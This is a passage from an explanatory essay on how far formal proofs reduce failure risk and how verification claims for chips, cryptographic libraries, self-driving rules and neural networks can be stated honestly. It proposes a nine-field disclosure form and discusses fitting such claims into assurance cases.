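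This calculation takes for granted that the table is in ascending order. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it isn't, and that one lookup in 100 fails in that case. The total becomes

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051

That is about 51 failures in 100,000 lookups, and 50 of them come from the false assumption about the table.

The value of the proof depends on that assumption too. Suppose that without a proof the search would have a 0.5 chance of containing a fault. The proof then makes failures caused by the program 50 times rarer, but the effect on the total is smaller:

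| Chance that the table is out of order | Failures per 100,000 lookups without the proof | With the proof | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 51 | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 60 | 11 | 5.4 times |
| 0.1% | 51 | 2 | 25 times |

The proof is useful in every row, but far more useful in a hospital that keeps its table in order. Once the proof exists, more work on the program achieves little. With a 5% chance of a disordered table, halving the chance of a fault in the search would prevent about one failure in 200,000 lookups, while halving the chance of a disordered table would prevent about 50. The hospital should therefore add a routine that checks the table's order before each use, rather than pay for a second proof of the search.

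Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, described the same effect in 2009. Murray and van Oorschot quote him as saying that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", so attackers and reviewers have to look at what remains. Fonseca and colleagues applied this idea with tests that target the tools, the specification and the shim layer rather than the verified code. These tests can detect 13 of the 16 bugs the team found.

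### Two ways to shut down a reactor

Littlewood's idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two separate systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. As with Mobileye's two perception subsystems, engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two complex systems, because an emergency that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

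*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that using the probability that the backup is imperfect avoids this problem. The backup either has a fault or it doesn't, whichever emergency occurs. If we know the probability that the main system fails and the probability that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both systems fail is therefore at most the product of the two. With probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², that is 10⁻⁵.

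They then add a term for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as an emergency. A cautious value of 10⁻⁵ for this term doubles the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering lowered both of the other probabilities to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would only fall to about 10⁻⁵ because of the shared mistakes.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer was giving the correct commands to the pumps, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. A separate device could detect the low fuel level, but the warning system would ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistaken idea, present in the requirements of several components, of how to judge whether a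 fuel computer was healthy. Proving that each component met its requirements would not have removed that mistake.

### Where could the probabilities come from?

Testing can support some of the estimates. If a program passes about 30,000 random tests without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Much lower rates would take too long to establish by testing. Rushby cites a calculation that it could take 114,000 years of testing to support the rate expected of critical aircraft systems, about one failure in a billion hours. One reason to want proofs is that they can support claims that no practical amount of testing can.

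The chance that a program is imperfect is harder to estimate, since nobody can observe it in a single program. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods, and asking what share would have a fault. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems as evidence. But supporting a 0.01 chance of imperfection with 95% confidence would take about 300 similar programs, all of them perfect, and a program can run for years without failing and still be imperfect.

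The figure therefore rests largely on expert judgment. Rushby thinks careful work could justify 10⁻⁴ for errors in the formal statements, another 10⁻⁴ for gaps in what the proof covers, and 10⁻⁵ for faults in the verifier. This ranking comes from personal experience, and later evidence only partly supports it. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 came from gaps around the verified code and only two from the specifications. Verifiers for neural networks also deserve less trust than Rushby gives to established theorem provers, because some have returned wrong answers in VNN-COMP.

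Littlewood and Rushby concede that there is no experience of assessing such probabilities, and that "we really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice". Multiplying the estimates is also a problem, because doubts about one often go with doubts about the other. Suppose the dose search came from either a careful team or a careless one, with equal probability. For the careful team, the probability of a fault is 0.001 and the probability of failure given a fault is 0.0001. For the careless team, they are 0.019 and 0.0019. The averages are 0.01 and 0.001, as before, but the chance of failure is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ rather than the 10⁻⁵ given by multiplying the averages, because the high figures occur together. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this dependence for systems with two channels, such as the one at Sizewell.

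Another approach avoids the problem by multiplying the claimed failure probabilities and adding the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% sure that the main system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies, and 90% sure that the chance of a fault in the backup is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85% sure that the combined failure rate is below one in 100 million. Someone who reports only "one in 100 million" leaves out the 15% doubt, which is far larger than the failure rate itself.

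Attacks are a more serious problem for the whole method, because the calculation concerns a randomly chosen use, while an attacker looks for the one input that makes the program fail and then uses it every time. A fault that would affect one lookup in a billion by chance can give an attacker who knows about it a reliable way in. For security, the useful parts of the calculation are the chance that the program has a fault and the chance that an assumption is false.

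The method also shows why certificates for a list of test images are such weak evidence of a neural network's overall safety. An image classifier that gets even one unaltered picture wrong is certainly imperfect, and no proof of local robustness can change that. But a simple verified monitor could serve as the backup. Littlewood and Rushby analyse systems in which a complex component does the work and a small program raises an alarm when it detects unsafe behaviour. The small program is much more likely to be perfect than the network, provided that the sensors it relies on don't fail in the same situations as the network's.

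## What should an honest claim about a verified component say?

Anyone who installs a verified monitor, or approves a machine that contains one, needs to know what its proof covers, and the word "verified" alone is not enough. Cohn wanted verification claims to state the level of the models, the features left out and the assumptions, and Kobeissi has called on vendors to explain the scope of their proofs more clearly. A form with nine fields can cover all of this, and each field would have exposed a problem that has already occurred.

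### The nine fields

1. The exact artefact and its version, including whether the proof concerns a design, source code or the program that runs. VIPER's manufacturers apparently worked from different documents than Cohn did. Brock and Hunt add that processors with the same part number have behaved differently from one revision to the next.
2. The property, in words and in symbols. With the formula in front of them, outsiders could have compared libcrux's specification of decompression with the published standard. Symbolic Software traced the wrong constant to the first version of that file, so the error had gone unnoticed for 18 months.
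3. The inputs covered, including the kind of distance. The Reluplex team wrote "sufficiently far away" about a very narrow range of headings. Cullen and colleagues also prove that a certificate for one distance can fail to cover attacks measured by another. For a network with two inputs, a straight-line certificate of 0.1 covers changes of only 0.071 if both inputs can change at once.
4. Every assumption, with the name of whoever checks it. Assumptions are explicit in a formal theorem, but Cohn noted that people easily overlook them in advertising and other informal summaries. Intel's press release on RSS left out the limits on braking. "Nobody" is an acceptable entry here, and a useful one.
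5. The tool, and what else people have to trust. The false statement about 12-bit numbers in libcrux arrived in a change labelled "remove admit", so a developer was trying to replace an unchecked claim with a real proof, but the default settings skipped the check. Even a verified tool needs this entry. Murray found false certificates, caused by rounding, from the certifier described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025).
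6. What lies outside the verification boundary. For WPA2, this entry would have included installing the key, which is the step that KRACK exploits.
7. The share of cases proved, refuted and undecided. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, mention that researchers verified a network version of ACAS Xu, but not that 36 of the Reluplex team's 171 checks ended in counterexamples.
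8. The link to a named hazard. For the vancomycin network, the entry would be "kidney damage from too much of the drug". A doctor would notice at once that the other hazard, an untreated infection, is missing.
9. What would make the claim lapse. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts" and warns that verified code may lose its guarantees when someone modifies it. Discoveries can have the same effect. Row-hammer attacks undermined a common assumption about memory chips without anyone touching the verified programs.

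The small network with a certificate at (0.8, 0.2) for ε = 0.1 makes a short example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artefact and version | Three equations: *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), *y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂. There is no program. |
| Property | The answer stays A: *y*(*x*′) > 0 for all *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − (0.8, 0.2)‖∞ ≤ 0.1 |
| Inputs covered | *x*₁ from 0.7 to 0.9 and *x*₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. This is 4% of all inputs if both values can range from 0 to 1. |
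| Assumptions, and who checks them | The arithmetic is exact: nobody |
| Tool, and what to trust | Interval bound propagation by hand, in four steps that any reader can recheck |
| Outside the boundary | Whether A is the right answer; all other inputs; any program, sensor or machine that might use the network |
| Results | 1 check: 1 proved, 0 refuted, 0 undecided |
| Named hazard | None |
| The claim lapses if | Anyone changes a number in the equations or the scale of the inputs |

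The entry "None" matters most because the network isn't part of any machine. A proof about it can't support a safety claim, however carefully worded.

A claim can lose its proof and still be true. Suppose an engineer changes the last equation to *y* = 2*h*₁ − 5*h*₂. The lower bound on the score becomes 2 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2, so the old steps no longer prove that the answer never changes. The true minimum is 0.2, so the answer still never changes, but somebody needs to prove this with a more precise method before repeating the claim.

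### A short version and a full version

The full version of the claim is the completed form. The short version is one sentence naming the artefact, the property, the inputs covered and the assumptions most likely to fail. For the small network, it could be "If the arithmetic is exact, the network answers A whenever *x*₁ is between 0.7 and 0.9 and *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3."

Whether to use the short or the full version should depend on what readers can do with the text. The short version is enough where people only learn that the component exists, as in a headline, a press release or a paper's abstract. The full version is needed wherever someone might buy, install, approve or rely on the component, such as in a code repository, a tender or an application to a regulator. A product page needs both, because some readers will install the product straight from it. The short version should always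 link to the full one.

### Four claims rewritten

The headline from MIT News was "How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough for the real world". The figures that Tjeng and colleagues published support this sentence:

> On 95.6% of test images, changing each pixel's brightness by up to a tenth of the full range can't make this digit-reading network give the wrong digit, rounding errors aside.

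That is too long for a headline, but "Method checks whether small brightness changes can fool AI that reads digits" is one word shorter than the original.

The VIPER advertisement promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". It is tempting to correct this to "a partial proof", but that would still mislead. The only finished proof concerned the major-state level, which Brock and Hunt describe as an abstraction created for the proof and not an integral part of the design. An accurate version in 1991 would have been:

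> VIPER has a formal specification, and its designers checked the circuit against it by simulation and informal argument, without a complete proof.

This keeps a real selling point, since few chips of the time had a formal specification at all.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that RSS "guarantees" that a self-driving car "will never cause an accident". The abstract of a keynote at the DATE conference adds the words "due to Planning", which are enough to exclude sensor errors. Both versions still depend on the special meaning of "cause", so it is safer to avoid the word:

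> If its sensors are right, nobody cuts in, and both cars brake within set limits, a car that follows RSS will not hit the car in front.

An earlier description of Cryspen's *libcrux* was "a formally verified cryptographic library in Rust". A more accurate one is hardly longer:

> libcrux is a pre-release cryptographic library in Rust, and parts of its code have machine-checked proofs.

Cryspen has since moved in this direction. In its revised description, the company distinguishes between code generated from the older HACL\* library and code it verifies directly in Rust, and warns that nobody has verified that the compiled programs resist side-channel attacks. Its product page makes a similar distinction.

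The documentation also has a short and a full version, with a badge on each part of the library and detailed notes on what the proofs cover. The weak point is the "verified" badge, which means that "most (or all)" of the code has proofs. A developer who relies on one function needs to know whether it is among the exceptions.

Old wording is hard to remove completely. Cryspen's *libcrux Architecture*, a page in the same release, says that every implementation in the library "is formally verified", although the next sentence begins to qualify this. But another badge in that release marks parts where most or all of the code has no proof yet.

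### How a proof enters an assurance case

An accurate claim about a component does not establish that the machine containing it is safe. An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the machine is safe for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s and proposes a stricter version.

An assurance case is structured as a tree. The top-level claim might be "The train is safe", an example from *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Narrower claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports the narrowest claims. Each branch includes an argument for why the lower items are enough to establish the one above.

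Bloomfield and Rushby want these arguments to be deductive wherever possible, so that the upper claim has to be true if the lower ones are. This usually takes a "side claim", for example that a list of hazards is complete. If nobody can support the side claim yet, they suggest inserting one that reads "something missing here", so that the gap stays visible. They also want developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one.

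A verifier's output is evidence for one narrow claim near the bottom of the tree. To judge how much a piece of evidence *e* supports a claim *c*, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure they describe is

(P(*e*|*c*) − P(*e*|¬*c*)) / (P(*e*|*c*) + P(*e*|¬*c*))

The score is close to 1 when the evidence is strong and close to 0 when the evidence would be about as likely whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a verifier proves local robustness for 80% of the inputs where it holds, and wrongly reports a proof for 0.1% of the inputs where it doesn't. A certificate then scores above 0.99 as evidence of local robustness at one input. But if 60% of networks that cope with rain would receive the certificate, and so would 50% of those that don't, the same certificate scores 0.09 as evidence that the network copes with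 rain. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using exact numbers like these and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, but the comparison shows that the strength of the evidence depends as much on the claim as on the proof.

The form should include the version for the same reason. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers validated a method for judging test results on the previous version of a system, whose requirements have since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without more information about those changes, the evidence is worth nothing for the new version.

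### A verified network inside a case

Grese and Pasareanu's *Verification of the learned model* gives an example from shared-control driving, in which a car sometimes hands control back to a person. A network classifies the driver's likely reaction time as slow, medium or fast. Engineers can use the verifier Marabou to prove that the network never assigns a particular wrong label to any input within a set distance of a given input.

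The example in the guidance is a proof that the network never labels a fast driver slow. Naming the hazard suggests checking the opposite error as well, because a car that mistakes a slow driver for a fast one may hand over too late. If the top claim is "The car hands over only to drivers who can respond in time", a proof about that error could support it together with these sub-claims:

- Specification: ruling out the label "fast" near the chosen inputs is a good enough translation of the safety requirement. Safety engineers would have to argue this from the time a handover takes and the situations in which one occurs.
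- Model fidelity: the network in the car computes the same labels as the one Marabou analysed. The evidence could include a file fingerprint, an analysis of rounding and tests on the car's own computer.
- Assumptions: the sensors measure the driver correctly, and the labels in the original data are right. Each assumption needs its own evidence and a person responsible for it.
- Monitoring in use: the car detects when an input lies outside the verified regions, and then does something safe.

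Grese and Pasareanu describe a way to support the last of these. An algorithm groups similar inputs that have the same label, and Marabou finds a radius around each group's centre within which the network's answer can't change. The car could store these regions and check whether each new input falls inside one. If it does, the proof applies to that input; otherwise, the car would use a fallback, such as warning the driver earlier. This check overcomes the main limitation of a certificate for a fixed list of inputs, though the label for a whole region could still be wrong.

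*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes using Marabou on two networks from a space application, each with a single layer of ten ReLU units. The networks are small enough for Marabou to settle every check, so an assurance case could report no undecided checks, but it would still need evidence for its other sub-claims.

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained network. Its six stages begin with defining what the network must do for the system to be safe and end with deploying the network. In the fifth stage, Hawkins and colleagues require a written justification that a formal property adequately represents the safety requirement. They write that knowing the network's answer stays the same when the pixel values of one image change by less than 0.06 "does little to inform the user" about how the network performs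 in rain.

AMLAS also calls for evidence that the formal model matches the trained network and that the assumptions are valid. Hawkins and colleagues include this claim in their diagram but leave it "not developed further". Developers have to work out that part of the argument themselves, even though it covers many of the failures behind the nine fields.

In the sixth stage, developers have to monitor the main assumptions while the system is in use. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light and hands control to a person when it gets too dark. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) links the safety argument for an automated parking system's object-detection network to evidence from operation, so that a computer can calculate how much confidence the argument deserves.

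Some doubt always remains, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as someone has examined each known doubt and decided that it is tolerable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds doubts about the setting where people use the system, which monitoring can help manage. These doubts can easily outweigh the one that a proof removes, as the disordered dose table did in the hospital's failure rate.

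### Four objections

Most people will not read a long list of conditions, as Murray and van Oorschot's comparison with insurance policies suggests, and assurance cases are longer still. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and reports that the method produces 34 separate pieces of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution leads to wordy cases full of evidence included "just in case", and even to the rejection of good systems.

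This justifies having a short version, but not dropping all the conditions, because a few readers make decisions that depend on them. The short version can omit whatever is true of every similar product. Kershaw was right that physical devices "wear out and break down", but that is true of every chip. The unfinished proof was specific to VIPER, and a buyer who knew about it could have acted on that knowledge.

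A company that writes "parts of its code have machine-checked proofs" could well also lose a customer to one that writes "formally verified". In the trial of careful press releases, they got as much news coverage as the rest, but the trial didn't measure sales. A single company can't do much about this, but a large buyer, such as a hospital group or a defence ministry, could require the completed form from every bidder. The second company would then have to write "nobody" or "none" wherever that was true.

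Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers still bear some responsibility for this even if they develop certificates for technical users, because people without technical training may end up relying on the certificates too. The news stories about MIT's method support this argument, since the paper stated its conditions and Trusted Reviews still left most of them out.

Too many caveats can also hide real progress. A description of CompCert that listed only its unverified parts would be accurate, but it would omit that years of random testing found no bugs in its verified middle end. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete. A claim can mostly avoid hiding progress by stating what was proved before giving the conditions. It can also include the component's record in use, as Bhargavan's account of HACL\* does.

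### Which of these recommendations have been tested?

Very few of these recommendations have been tested. The press-release trial covered only health news, so applying its result to verification is a matter of judgement. The advice to rerun every proof after each change is based on cases such as libcrux, not on a controlled comparison.

Assurance 2.0 comes mainly from practical experience and philosophical argument. Hawkins and colleagues left fuller examples of AMLAS to "planned case studies and future experiments". *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows that developers can apply AMLAS to a real design, but one case can't establish that systems assured with it fail less often.

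The choice of these nine fields is a judgement too. They come from known failures, so naturally they would have exposed those failures. But the people responsible might not have filled them in correctly. Cryspen's status table was a similar form, and it listed "yes" for proofs that the computer had skipped. Where possible, software should therefore fill in the results directly from the verifier's output, much as Amazon keeps machine-readable records of its proofs.

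Nobody has tested the rule for choosing between the short and the full version either. Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects what users expect, and note that similar research on privacy guarantees has begun. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing buyers a headline, a short version or a full version of the same claim, then asking them which failures the proof rules out.
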